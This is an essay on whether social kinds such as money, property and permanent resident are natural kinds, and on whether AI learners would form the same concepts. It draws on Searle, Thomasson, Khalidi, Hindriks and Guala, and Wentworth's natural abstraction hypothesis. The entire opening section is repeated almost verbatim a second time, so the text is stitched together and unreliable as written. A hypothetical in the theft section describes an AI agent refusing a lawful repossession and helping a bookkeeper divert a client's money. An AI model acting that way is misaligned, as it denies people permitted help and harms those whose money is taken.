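# Social kinds as natural kinds: whether AI learners would recover categories made by institutions

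## What it would mean for an AI to recover a social category

Social kinds are groupings of people, things and events that exist only where people live together, such as money, marriages, wars, governments and recessions. Social ontology studies what such things are. Epstein (2025), in *Social Ontology*, finds its questions among the early Greeks, who disagreed over whether justice and language came from nature or from agreement. Philosophers of science ask which of our groupings follow real divisions in the world, and they call those groupings "natural kinds". The chemical elements are the stock example. Whether a social kind can also be a natural kind is a question for both fields. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because engineers build systems that form their own concepts from data, and people then give those systems instructions that use words like "money", "owner" and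 "theft".

### Recession, money and permanent resident

The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, sorts social kinds by what people have to think for them to exist. Recessions require very little such thought. Whether an economy is in recession depends on trade, demand, industrial activity and unemployment, and it can be in one even if nobody there has ever had the idea of a recession.

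Money needs more. A currency with several denominations presupposes rules, and nobody can introduce such rules without thinking about money. But people need not think about every single piece of it. A ten-dollar bill that drops straight from the printing press into a crack in the floorboards, and that no one ever sees, is still a ten-dollar bill. (The example comes from John Searle, whose theory of institutions Khalidi is partly answering.)

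Recovering the legal category of permanent resident requires still more. The status exists because officials of some state wrote rules defining who counts as a permanent resident, and each holder has it because an official judged that she met the conditions. Officials can get the facts wrong, for instance by believing that an applicant has a criminal record when she has none, but their decision usually determines her status anyway.

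Even money depends on more than what people think. A currency made of ice would not work in a warm country, nor would one made of rocks the size of the moon.

### Kinds, categories and projection

A kind is a grouping in the world, and a category is someone's concept of such a grouping. Either can exist without the other. Racism plausibly existed before anyone had the category *racism*, and chemists once had the category *phlogiston*, a substance supposedly given off by burning things, though no such substance existed. Khalidi (2023) warns in *Natural Kinds* that we cannot compare a category directly with its kind, because we have access to the kind only through our categories. We can, however, see how well a category helps us predict and explain things.

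The social kind (if there is one), the category people have of it, and the category an AI forms are three different things. An AI system recovers a social category when it forms, from its own observations, a concept that sorts cases as the human concept does, including new cases. It might do this by tracking the kind itself, much as two astronomers agree because they are looking at the same planet, or by picking up how people talk. These are different achievements, though they can look the same from outside for a long time.

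Some categories are much more useful than others, and the usual test is projectability. A category is projectable when findings about the members we have observed extend to those we have not. More exactly, a predicate P is projectable relative to a predicate Q if we can legitimately infer from the fact that something is P that it is Q. For example, someone who learns that a sample is beryllium can infer that it melts at 1560 K, as every other sample of beryllium does. By contrast, the category of things with a mass of one kilogram, which for Khalidi include his laptop and a pineapple he bought, supports only trivial inferences, such as that each has a mass of less than two kilograms.

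The category of permanent resident is harder to place. If the law bars people with criminal records from the status, then discovering that permanent residents have no criminal record, at least when they gain the status, is like the discovery about the pineapple, because the rule put that property there. Discovering that most permanent residents live in cities would be different, because that doesn't follow from the definition. Khalidi cites a Canadian statistic that virtually all of the roughly 1.8 million immigrants who arrived in the 1990s settled in one of 27 metropolitan areas. The statistic is about immigrants, so it only suggests that the same is true of permanent residents.

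Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle underlies this question. "Grue" applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined so far supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as it supports "all emeralds are green". We project green and not grue, and the emeralds alone do not explain why. Khalidi suspects that the puzzle may have no satisfactory answer, and he turns to a question he thinks is more tractable, which is why the properties we are familiar with cluster together. That is reasonable for a theory of human science, but less so when the learner is a machine whose habits of projection we did not inherit and may not know.

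### Why "natural" misleads

The name "natural kind" seems to be something of an accident. The logician John Venn used it in 1866 and credited it to John Stuart Mill, who had written of "real Kinds". Khalidi gives three reasons for regretting the word "natural". First, it has too many opposites (artificial, social, supernatural, conventional, arbitrary), and a reader may pick the wrong one. Second, a reader who picks "social" or "artificial" will conclude from the word alone that there are no natural kinds in human society. Third, people easily slide from "natural" to "normal", or to how things ought to be, although being a natural kind implies neither.

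For these reasons some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, prefer the term "real kind" to "natural kind". Both terms refer to a grouping whose members share properties for a reason, so that what we learn about some of them holds for others. Members of an arbitrary grouping have nothing in common beyond the feature that picked them out. In his encyclopedia entry *Natural Kinds*, Khalidi (2024) uses marriage to show that a convention need not be arbitrary in this sense. Being married is a matter of convention, yet in many societies unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment.

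In his 2015 paper, he is stricter. He denies that the properties a rule attaches to permanent resident are enough to make it a natural kind, although he allows that the status may become one if it enters into new causal patterns. I think the two positions are compatible only if we ask whether each shared property came from the rule or from what happened afterwards.

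## What it would mean for an AI to recover a social category

Social kinds are groupings of people, things and events that exist only where people live together, such as money, marriages, wars, governments and recessions. Social ontologists ask what such things are, and *Social Ontology* (Epstein, 2025) traces their questions to the early Greeks, who disagreed over whether justice and language came from nature or from agreement. Philosophers of science ask which of our groupings follow real divisions in the world, and they call those groupings "natural kinds". The chemical elements are the standard example. Whether a social kind can also be a natural kind is a question for both fields. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because engineers build systems that form their own concepts from data, and people then give those systems instructions that use words like "money", "owner" and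 "theft".

### Recession, money and permanent resident

The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, sorts social kinds by what people must think for those kinds to exist. Whether an economy is in a recession depends on trade, demand, industrial activity and unemployment, so it can be in one even if nobody there has ever had the idea of a recession.

Money does depend on thoughts about money. A currency with several denominations presupposes rules, and nobody can introduce such rules without having money in mind. But people need not think about every single piece of it. A ten-dollar bill that drops straight from the printing press into a crack in the floorboards, and that no one ever sees, is still a ten-dollar bill. (The example comes from John Searle, whose theory of institutions Khalidi is partly answering.)

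The legal status of permanent resident depends on people's thoughts in two ways. The status exists because officials of some state wrote rules for who counts as a permanent resident, and each person holds it because an official judged that she met the conditions. Officials can get the facts wrong, for instance by believing an applicant has a criminal record when she has none, but their judgment usually determines her status anyway.

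Physical facts still set limits, at least for money. Ice could not serve as currency in a warm country, and neither could rocks the size of the moon.

### Kinds, categories and projection

A kind is a grouping in the world, and a category is someone's concept of it. Either can exist without the other. Racism plausibly existed before anyone had the category *racism*, and chemists once had the category *phlogiston*, a substance supposedly given off by burning things, though no such substance existed. Khalidi (2023) warns in *Natural Kinds* that we cannot compare a category directly with its kind, because we reach the kind only through our categories. We can, however, see how well a category helps us predict and explain things.

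The social kind (if there is one), the category people have of it, and the category an AI forms are three different things. An AI recovers a social category when it forms a concept from its own observations that sorts cases, including new ones, as the human concept does. It might do this by tracking the kind itself, much as two astronomers agree because they are looking at the same planet, or by picking up how people talk. These are different achievements, but they can look the same to an observer for a long time.

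Some categories are much more worth having than others, and the usual test is projectability. A category is projectable when findings about the members we have observed extend to those we have not. More exactly, a predicate P is projectable relative to a predicate Q if we can legitimately infer that something is Q from the fact that it is P. *Beryllium* is projectable because we can infer that any sample of beryllium melts at 1560 K. Khalidi's examples of things with a mass of one kilogram include his laptop and a pineapple he bought. We can infer only trivialities from the fact that something has that mass, such as that its mass is less than two kilograms.

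*Permanent resident* is harder to place. If the law bars people with criminal records from the status, then discovering that new permanent residents have no criminal record is like the discovery about the pineapple, because the rule put that property there. Discovering that most permanent residents live in cities would be different, because the definition doesn't imply it. Khalidi cites a Canadian statistic that virtually all of the roughly 1.8 million immigrants who arrived in the 1990s settled in one of 27 metropolitan areas. That statistic is about immigrants, so it only suggests that the same is true of permanent residents.

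The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a well-known puzzle that underlies this question. He invented the predicate "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined so far supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". We project "green" rather than "grue" onto unexamined emeralds, and the emeralds alone do not explain why. Khalidi suspects that the puzzle may have no satisfactory answer, and turns to the question, which he thinks is more tractable, of why the properties we are familiar with cluster together. That is reasonable for a theory of human science, but less so when the learner is a machine whose habits of projection we do not share and may not know.

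### Why "natural" misleads

The name "natural kind" seems to be something of an accident. The logician John Venn used it in 1866 and credited it to John Stuart Mill, though Mill had written of "real Kinds". Khalidi gives three reasons for regretting the word "natural". It has too many opposites (artificial, social, supernatural, conventional, arbitrary), and a reader may pick the wrong one. Anyone who picks "social" or "artificial" will conclude from the word alone that human society contains no natural kinds. People also slide easily from "natural" to "normal", or to how things ought to be, though the existence of a kind does not imply that it is normal or desirable.

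Some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, prefer the term "real kind" to "natural kind". Both terms refer to a grouping whose members share properties for a reason, so that what we learn about some of them holds of others. Members of an arbitrary grouping have nothing in common beyond the feature that picked them out. Khalidi's (2024) encyclopedia entry *Natural Kinds* uses marriage to show that a conventional category need not be arbitrary. Being married is a matter of convention, yet in many societies unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. His 2015 paper is stricter. In it he denies that properties attached by a rule make *permanent resident* a natural kind, though he allows that the status may become one if it enters into new causal patterns.

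Some philosophers use "natural kind" more narrowly. *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about ‘natural kinds’* describes metaphysicians for whom natural kinds may exist only at the level of fundamental physics, and on that usage money is not a natural kind. Another tradition requires natural kinds to be independent of minds, which would also exclude money. Ereshefsky (2019), in *Natural Kinds Mind Independence and Defeasibility*, proposes replacing that requirement with defeasibility, meaning that what we find out could overturn the classification.

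### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Goodman's emeralds suggest that two learners could meet the same world and form different categories. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a wide range of learners in the same environment would for the most part form roughly the same concepts. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), has developed the hypothesis over several years. He states it most plainly in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He proposes that the physical world has a broad class of abstractions on which many kinds of mind would converge, and that these are mostly the ones humans use. They consist mostly of information that is relevant at a distance, because very little of the detail about any small part of the world reaches parts far away. A water bottle contains roughly a mole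 of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

Wentworth's favourite evidence is that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. By his rough count, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and everything else. Each labelled image rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so a learner that started with all of them would need some 2^1,000,000 labelled images. It therefore seems right that the baby already has a short list of things a word could mean. But that list could come from the world, as Wentworth thinks, or from features of the brain that all humans share. If it comes from the brain, the baby's learning is not evidence about what a machine would learn.

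So more of the evidence has to come from comparing humans with machines. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that neural networks appear to represent many concepts that people can recognise, and that engineers have successfully grafted and merged separate networks. They call the evidence of convergence ample but say that no one has had a guarantee of it, because two models can make identical predictions with entirely different internal structures, a point they take from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Their paper works out mathematical conditions under which one learner's concept must be translatable into another's. There is also a mundane explanation for some of the convergence. In a discussion of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, the 2021 post in which Wentworth set out his research plan, one commenter observed that training a system on pictures with English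 captions strongly rewards learning the concepts of English speakers. Such a system would pick up the way people talk whether or not it matches the structure of the world.

Another commenter on the same post doubted that the hypothesis would extend from trees to justice. He argued that people's concept of justice depends partly on their social instincts, and so on accidents of evolution that a learner could not reconstruct just by looking at the thing itself. But he also noted that an unnatural concept can become natural if sufficiently influential agents use it, since others then need it to predict events far away. Wentworth agreed. *Permanent resident* looks like a good candidate for such a concept, given how many employers, banks and border guards act on it.

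### An instruction about theft

People state what they want in high-level words. Wentworth says in the AXRP interview that humans care about trees and windows and not much about fluctuations in quantum fields, so anyone who wants a machine to respect human wishes has to get the high-level concepts across. Suppose someone tells an AI agent not to steal, and the agent has learned to count as theft any case in which a person takes a thing, without asking, from where someone else keeps it. This concept and ours will cover nearly all the same everyday cases. But the agent will refuse to help a bank lawfully repossess a car at night, and it may well help a bookkeeper quietly pay a client's money into her own account. In both cases the agent is following the instruction as it understands it. An instruction about theft is safe only if the agent's concept of theft matches ours, and agreement on familiar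 cases is weak evidence that it does.

Asking whether an AI would recover "our" social categories also requires specifying which society's categories are meant, and at what time. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats it as a commonplace that peoples on different continents, with different languages, arrive at something like the concept of water. Epstein notes that categories of property, by contrast, differ between societies, and that some societies have none. The jurist Samuel von Pufendorf collected examples in 1672, including that an animal caught on another person's land belongs to the catcher in some societies and to the landowner in others. A learner could not tell just by watching a man take such an animal home whether he was stealing it. Property categories also change within a society. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an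 indefinite height, but the law changed after aeroplanes made this unworkable.

### Four questions

The question whether an AI would recover a social category is really four questions, and one category can get different answers to them.

1. Does the category have clustered properties? Its members must share more than whatever got them into it, or there is nothing for a learner to find except the rule.
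2. What keeps the properties clustered? Trade and unemployment may hold a recession's features together without anyone's help, whereas a legislature can add a condition to permanent residence this year and remove it the next.
3. Would different learners find the cluster? A real regularity can still escape a learner that has the wrong data, or that projects as Goodman's emerald-watcher might.
4. Is the cluster they find the category that people mean?

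Agreement among different learners is not enough to show that they have recovered a social category. Several systems of different design might watch a village where neighbours borrow tools freely, and all converge on the concept of who has which tool at the moment. This concept captures a regularity and predicts who will be digging tomorrow. But a villager who complains that someone has stolen her spade is talking about who owns it, which is a different concept.

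## How rules and acceptance create money and property

A villager's spade is hers even while a neighbour is digging with it, and nothing in the wood or steel makes it so. John Searle set out the best-known theory of how this can be true in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) and revised it in later work. He asks how money, property and marriages can exist only because people believe they exist, when it is a matter of fact whether the note in someone's pocket is a ten-dollar bill, and that person can be wrong about it.

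According to Khalidi, Searle answers this problem by distinguishing two senses of "subjective". A thing is ontologically subjective if it exists only because someone feels it or thinks of it, as a toothache does. A judgement is epistemically subjective if its truth depends on somebody's attitudes or feelings, like the judgement that the portrait on a ten-dollar bill is ugly. For Searle, money is ontologically subjective, but the judgement "this is a ten-dollar bill" is epistemically objective, so an investigator can get it right or wrong. Khalidi agrees that money depends on minds but denies that this makes it ontologically subjective.

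### X counts as Y

Some rules regulate what people could do anyway, and others make a new activity possible. "Keep to the right" is a regulative rule, since people could drive without it. The rules of chess are constitutive. Without them people could push carved pieces around a board, but nobody could give checkmate. Regulative rules have the form "do X" or "if Y, do X", and constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C". Guala and Hindriks (2014), in *A Unified Social Ontology*, take an example from football, where a ball going into the net is the X, a goal is the Y and the match is the C. Searle's own example is that bills from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing count as money in the United States. (In fact the Federal Reserve issues them, as Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, point out, so even the leading theorist of the rule misstated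 it slightly.)

A constitutive rule has effect only while people accept it, and Searle thinks they accept it collectively, as a "we". They accept that a thing has a certain status, which lets it do something its physical make-up alone could not. A knife can cut because it is hard and sharp, but a banknote can buy bread only because people accept it as money. Searle calls a function that depends on such a status a "status function". In one of his examples, a wall at first keeps strangers out because they cannot climb it. After it has decayed over the years into a mere marker, it keeps them out only because everyone still treats it as a boundary.

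Status functions carry rights, duties, permissions and obligations, which Searle calls "deontic powers". The owner of the spade may use it or lend it, and a borrower must give it back. Searle holds that these powers give people reasons for acting that do not depend on what they want, and that no other animal, as far as we know, has anything like them. He tests whether a fact is institutional by asking whether it implies that somebody has a right, a duty or an authorisation.

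One status can serve as the X for another. A couple who say certain words before a registrar count as married, and their marriage may in turn count towards a residence permit. The registrar holds her office only because a government appointed her, and the government has its authority because people accept it. Searle expects these chains to end in ordinary things such as bodies, noises and bits of paper. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, points out that the formula does not quite fit laws and corporations. Legislators who pass a law by raising their hands create something new that is not identical with any object in the room, rather than giving a new status to their hands or the paper. For such cases she rewrites the rule so that a law comes into existence when certain conditions hold.

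People can accept a whole type of thing or accept its instances one at a time. A ten-dollar bill that falls unseen through the floorboards is money because people accept the type. Searle thought that other kinds, such as war, need acceptance case by case. He imagines a cocktail party in Paris that gets so out of hand that more people die than at the Battle of Austerlitz, and says it is still not a war because nobody there thinks it is one. Khalidi disagrees. If a border skirmish escalated and dragged on for months, he argues, historians could rightly decide from the troop numbers and casualties that it was a war, even if neither side had declared war or thought of it as one. He also thinks it would be perverse to say that a war took place if two countries declared war but settled the matter before anyone fired a shot.

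Thomasson thinks the difference between accepting types and accepting instances is superficial, because in both cases the community accepts a general rule. The rule for presidents includes, among its conditions, that people have sworn in and recognised the particular person. That seems right, but the difference still matters a good deal for learning the category. A learner can often identify a genuine bill by examining it, but can identify a president only by finding out what other people have done.

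### What a community cannot get wrong

Searle claimed that every social concept depends on people applying it, so that part of being a K is being regarded as a K. Thomasson shows that this is too broad. Recessions and racism can exist where nobody has the idea of them, and 70% of a population may support the death penalty without anyone having counted. These facts depend on what people think, but not on what they think about recession, racism or the statistic.

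In 2010 Searle conceded the point about recessions but called them "systematic fallouts" of institutional facts, since there can be no recessions unless people accept money and trade. Khalidi objects that Searle never says whether recessions follow from these facts causally or by definition, and it is an open question whether every such kind is the fallout of an institution. Searle's reply doesn't undermine Thomasson's conclusion, because people can think about money without thinking about recessions. A community that understands its money perfectly may still have to discover its recessions by research. Searle did not concede the point about racism. He argued that racists assign a status to certain people, and that a status cannot exist unless somebody represents it. Khalidi answers that racists need to represent race, not racism.

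Thomasson's other, more surprising result is about kinds that do depend on rules. Realists think that something can be gold even if nobody knows anything about what makes it gold, and that everything we believe about gold's nature could be wrong. Thomasson calls these the Ignorance Principle and the Error Principle, and argues that both fail for institutional kinds within the community that maintains them.

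Her argument starts from a condition on what it takes to belong to such a kind. Let K be an institutional kind such as money:

x is K if and only if there is some set of conditions C such that (a) the community accepts that anything meeting C is K, and (b) x meets C.

Suppose a community accepts that any cowrie shell is money. Then (a) and (b) both hold for each cowrie shell, so each one is money. The community could not discover that cowries had never been money, in the way that people who classed whales as fish discovered their mistake, because its acceptance makes being a cowrie shell sufficient for being money. The community also could not be completely ignorant of what makes something money. If there is any money, then by (a) the community accepts some conditions for it, and by the same argument those conditions are correct.

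Thomasson's argument rules out error only about the conditions that a community accepts as sufficient. People can still be wrong about which conditions are necessary, where their institutions come from (as when they believe that God appointed the king), and what their institutions do. Thomasson mentions Marxist and feminist claims that practices involving money and the division of labour have oppressive effects that nobody intended or noticed, and her argument leaves open whether these claims are true. Outsiders can be wrong even about the sufficient conditions, and the community itself is protected from error about them only while it continues to accept the rule.

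Legal concepts raise a further complication because their conditions often have exceptions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that necessary and sufficient conditions can't define a contract, since a signature obtained under duress doesn't bind and judges reason from earlier cases. Thomasson includes all this in the accepted condition, so that something is a contract if judges following the accepted rules, exceptions and precedents would regard it as one. This preserves the principle, but what the community "cannot get wrong" is now partly a procedure for deciding, and a person could know the procedure without knowing its result in a hard case.

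It also matters whose acceptance counts. Epstein discusses *Mabo v Queensland (No. 2)*, a 1992 decision of the High Court of Australia. Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people claimed title to land on Mer Island, where the Meriam had lived since before British colonisation. Queensland replied that native title had never existed there. The court considered the Meriam's permanent buildings along the coast, their named villages and their customs about who was to live where. It rejected the doctrine that Australia had been practically unoccupied before James Cook arrived, and ruled that there could be native title. Epstein asks why British common law's conditions for ownership should be the right ones for deciding this. Thomasson's principle implies that neither the Meriam nor the common lawyers could have been wholly wrong about what counted as owning land under their own rules, but it does not settle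 whose rules should govern the island.

### A field worth 4 and a fight costing 6

Searle argues that people keep to these rules, even when breaking them would benefit them, because they recognise obligations. Many economists and game theorists start instead from incentives, and ask when it is in each person's interest to follow a rule given that others do. Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala base their rival to Searle's theory on this idea.

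Suppose two strangers want the same field, which is worth 4 to each of them. Each can fight for it or yield. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers injuries that lower their payoff by 6, so each expects (4 − 6)/2 = −1. If both yield, they share the field and get 2 each. These figures are illustrative. Hindriks and Guala use a simpler table with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2.

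| | The other fights | The other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **You fight** | −1 | 4 |
| **You yield** | 0 | 2 |

A player does better by fighting if everyone else yields (4 rather than 2) and by yielding if everyone else fights (0 rather than −1), so neither habit will last. The players cannot tell who should give way, so the only stable arrangement that treats them alike is for each to fight with some probability p. Fighting then earns −p + 4(1 − p) on average, and yielding earns 2(1 − p). These are equal when p = 2/3, and each player earns about 0.67. The average is this low because both players fight in four meetings out of nine, and each of those fights destroys 6, which is more than the field is worth.

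If everyone follows the rule that the first occupant keeps the field, whoever arrived first fights if challenged, and the latecomer yields. Someone who arrives first half the time gets 4 when first and 0 otherwise, an average of 2. Neither side gains by breaking the rule on its own. A latecomer who fights gets −1 instead of 0, so someone who always fought would average 1.5. An occupant who yields gets 2 instead of 4, so someone who always yielded would average 1. The rule can therefore hold even if nobody is kind or believes in a right to the field.

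Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium when no player would do better by changing only her own strategy. The first-occupant rule is a *correlated* equilibrium, in which the players base their choices on a signal both can observe, as drivers do at a traffic light. With Hindriks and Guala's payoffs, players earn on average 1 if they choose at random and 1.5 if they follow the rule.

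The opposite rule would work just as well. If everyone followed the rule that the newcomer takes the field, newcomers would fight, occupants would yield, each would again average 2, and neither side would gain by deviating. So the payoffs explain why there should be some rule but not why there should be this one. Guala and Hindriks illustrate this with an invented story about two peoples, the Nuer and the Dinka, who graze cattle on opposite sides of a river. When the river dries up, each stays on its own side, although nothing stops them from crossing. They could have let the weather or the day of the week decide who grazes where, but the old riverbed stands out because it marks where each people has always grazed. Guala and Hindriks admit that game theory does not explain why people settle on one signal and not another, and they leave the question to history, psychology and biology.

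The rule also depends on fights doing enough harm. If the field were worth 8 and the harm from a fight were still 6, a latecomer who fought would expect (8 − 6)/2 = 1, which is better than the nothing she gets by yielding. Everyone would fight and average 1, though they would average 4 if they kept to the rule. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse than if neither had defected. Guala and Hindriks propose that norms work by adding a penalty for breaking the rule, which may be a fine, other people's resentment or the offender's own guilt. If a latecomer who fights expects a penalty of more than 1, the first-occupant rule is stable again. They deliberately leave the source of the penalty open, and think there are probably several.

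### Rules that people actually follow

Hindriks and Guala conclude that institutions are rules in equilibrium. Both parts are necessary. Rules alone are not enough, because people ignore some rules. In 2010 ten French ministers proposed repealing a 1799 law that forbade women to wear trousers, which nobody had tried to enforce for a long time. On many American highways the official limit is 65 miles an hour, but many cars travel between 65 and 75. The police seldom bother with anyone going slightly over 65, and drivers know it, so the effective limit is about 75.

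Equilibria alone are not enough either, because some animals have them. Male speckled wood butterflies look for mates in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. When another male flies into an occupied patch, the two skirmish briefly and the intruder nearly always leaves. This looks just like the first-occupant rule. Hindriks and Guala deny that it is an institution, because the butterflies can play only this one strategy. People represent their rules in symbols and can replace one rule with another.

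An institution looks like a rule to the people in it ("graze north of the riverbed") and like a regularity to an observer (the Nuer graze to the north). The economist Masahiko Aoki (2015) broadly supports the combined account, but thinks that the institution should be the linguistic representation that sums up how people play. Hindriks and Guala count Robert Sugden's earlier work on conventions among the pure equilibrium theories. Sugden replies that his approach suited its purpose, which was to explain conventions.

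### Doing without the word "property"

If this is right, constitutive rules are less special than Searle thought. Hindriks and Guala argue that anyone can turn a regulative rule into a constitutive one by adding a word, and turn it back by removing the word. They start with a regulative rule:

- If you are the first to occupy a piece of land, you have the right to its exclusive use.

Then they introduce a term, which they write as "property*" because it stands for something much simpler than real property, and split the rule in two:

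- If you are the first to occupy a piece of land, it is your property*.
- If a piece of land is your property*, you have the right to its exclusive use.

They call the first half a base rule because it gives the condition for having the status. They call the second a status rule because it gives the consequences of having it. Together the two halves make up a constitutive rule, and Searle's "X counts as Y" is an abbreviation that leaves out the status rule. Deleting "property*" and joining the halves restores the original rule. They add that the new term meets the logician Nuel Belnap's two tests for a rigorous definition: we can always do without it, and it lets us draw no new conclusions except statements that use the term itself. On their view, people who accepted only the original rule would have the same institution.

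On their account, the word "property" saves effort. Nobody has coined a noun for the institution of driving on the left, because one short rule covers it, but property involves many more rules. Suppose there are three ways of acquiring a field (occupying it, buying it and inheriting it) and five things that an owner may do with it. Without the word "property", people would need fifteen rules to connect each way of acquiring a field with each permitted use. With the word they need eight, three for becoming an owner and five for what owners may do. The word also makes the rules easier to change. A legislature that wants owners to pay a tax can add one rule about property, instead of one for each way of acquiring it. So the word may still be useful over time, even if we could in principle eliminate it today.

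### Objections to the rewriting

Searle rejected Hindriks and Guala's whole approach, mainly because, in his view, it assumes what it needs to explain. The strategies in the land game are instructions to use the land if you arrived first and otherwise not to use it. The rule they are supposed to amount to says that the first occupant has a *right*. But instructions do not add up to a right, because an owner is free to leave her field unused.

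Guala and Hindriks give a partial answer by restating the rules so that the Nuer may graze north of the river and the Dinka may not. A permission is just the absence of a prohibition, and a prohibition is a rule that lowers the payoff of anyone who breaks it. This deals with the idle owner. But being under an obligation seems to be more than facing a lower payoff. A toll makes a road expensive to use without making it wrong to use, while a fine of the same size can be the penalty for doing something wrong, even if the payoffs are identical. Guala and Hindriks could reply that people feel resentment and guilt about the fined act and not about the toll, which is probably true. But it is not obvious that people resent a trespasser because resentment is part of the payoff for trespassing, rather than because he has violated a right.

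Promises show the difficulty more clearly. Searle's reason for driving on the right is that everyone else does, and he would switch if they all switched. His reason for keeping his promise is that he made it, and that would still be a reason if most people broke theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma that Guala and Hindriks use to show how norms help, a norm lowers the payoff of a player who defects while the other cooperates. If other people's defection excuses yours, that isn't much like promising. If the norm instead lowers the payoff of anyone who defects, whatever others do, and lowers it enough, everyone will cooperate. But then nobody's choice depends on anyone else's, and the idea of equilibrium explains very little. In *Understanding institutions*, Hindriks and Guala (2015) replied to Searle and other critics that an account of institutions should be compatible with different theories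 of how people come to override their selfish desires. That is a reasonable requirement for a general theory, but it doesn't answer Searle's question about the source of obligation.

It is unclear how far institutional terms can be eliminated. The elimination works well for property* because people could occupy and use land without any institution. But the rule for dollar bills mentions the body that issues them, which is itself an institution. To remove all the institutional words, we would have to rewrite the rules for that body, and then the rules for the government that set it up. Chess is harder, because a move mostly leads to other moves and checkmate leads to a win, and the rules of chess define both moves and wins. Guala and Hindriks say that their method is perfectly general. Perhaps it is, but one rule about grazing is weak evidence that the method would work for central banking.

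Searle has two further objections that seem weaker. First, he says that real societies do not give land to whoever gets there first. The closest American example, the Homestead Act of 1862, was imposed by the federal government and required settlers to live on a plot, build a house and farm for five years. This is true, but the land game was not meant to describe the history of American land law. Second, he says that driving on the right is not an institution in the sense that money is, because it does not create rights and duties in the same way. Hindriks and Guala reply that by this standard etiquette would not be an institution either. Much of this disagreement is about how to use the word "institution". Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, distinguishes defining institutions from understanding or analysing them, and Searle and his opponents do seem to be doing different tasks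 part of the time.

### Two learners

If Searle and Thomasson are right, a learner that can read a society's rules has a large advantage over one that can only watch how people behave. The conditions a community accepts for ownership are correct because the community accepts them, so a learner that knows them has nothing deeper to discover about what makes a thing somebody's property. But it has to find the rules people accept, which are not always the written ones. A learner reading French statutes in 2009 would have found one that barred women from wearing trousers, but learned nothing about how people dressed. Some conventions are not written down at all, since people can sustain them by imitating one another.

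On Searle's theory, the watcher is like a foreigner Thomasson describes, who points at a pile of dollar bills and makes up a word for whatever has the same institutional features. He can refer to money this way, but he may be wrong about everything that makes it money. A watcher in a village could see who uses each field and who gives way, but not a right that nobody had ever exercised or challenged. It would need to see somebody borrow a tool and return it, or a neighbour complain and get compensation, before it could tell owning something from merely having it.

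The watcher looks better off under Hindriks and Guala's theory. If an institution is a set of strategies together with the incentives that support them, then every part of it can show up in what people do in some circumstance. The watcher might arrive at something like the concept of property without hearing the word, because the concept would let it store eight rules instead of fifteen. The reader is worse off, because it also needs to know whether people have any reason to follow the rules it has read. It couldn't learn from written rules alone, for example, that the speed limit is 75 in practice.

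But "under one circumstance or another" is a demanding condition. Suppose that in one valley the first person to occupy each field always happens to live nearest to it. The rules "the first occupant keeps it" and "the nearest household keeps it" then both fit everything the watcher has seen, much as "green" and "grue" both fit the emeralds. The reader could learn which rule the villagers follow from a single sentence, if they had written it down or would answer a question, but the watcher has to wait until someone clears a new field that is nearer to another household.

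A learner that only watches behavior would also have trouble distinguishing the villagers from the butterflies. In a village where the rule never changes, occupants keep their fields and intruders leave, and butterflies do the same with patches of sunlight in a wood. Hindriks and Guala think the villagers have an institution because they could adopt a different rule, such as allotting the fields by lottery. Until the villagers change the rule, the learner has no evidence that they could.

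## Whether categories made by rules have properties that cluster

A learner can find out from a country's immigration statute who counts as a permanent resident there. The category helps it predict anything else only if permanent residents share further properties and those properties stay together for a reason. Richard Boyd, Matthew Slater and Muhammad Ali Khalidi disagree about what that reason has to be, and categories made by rules fit some of their accounts better than others.

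### Species, thermostats and nodes

Boyd's favourite case is the biological species. The members of a species share many features of anatomy, physiology and behaviour, but they share them imperfectly, so nobody can list conditions that all and only the members meet. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) argued that what unites a species is causal, in reply to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who had concluded that people, not nature, make such loose groupings. The members of a species interbreed, and the exchange of genes helps to keep their other features together. Boyd called such a kind a homeostatic property cluster, borrowing the physiologist's word for the way a body keeps its temperature steady. He defined it by a set of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that make them do so. Only research can show how much each property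 and mechanism counts. Boyd thinks a good definition should leave some cases undecided, because one species splits into two through intermediate populations.

He extended the account to social kinds. He argued that because nobody can tell before investigating which generalisations will hold up, anyone who wants to predict or explain has to fit categories to the causes at work in the world, in economics as much as in chemistry. When people don't use a category to predict or explain, they can draw its boundaries as they like. *Gene* should therefore contain little convention, while *fish fork* should be largely arbitrary. Being legally married in New York State is a mixed case. Its legal definition involves consent, a psychological notion that figures in explanations of what people do, but it also involves properly ordained clergy, a more arbitrary requirement.

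Hacking also objected that social kinds shift because people change when others classify them. Boyd grants that they do, but he holds that a classification affects the world only through ordinary causes, such as what people do once they have adopted it. He calls this the metaphysical innocence of social practice. Today's historians, for example, cannot change the dead by reclassifying them. Anyone who thinks the effects of classifying make social knowledge impossible has to explain why they should undermine, for instance, every generalisation about unemployment and wages.

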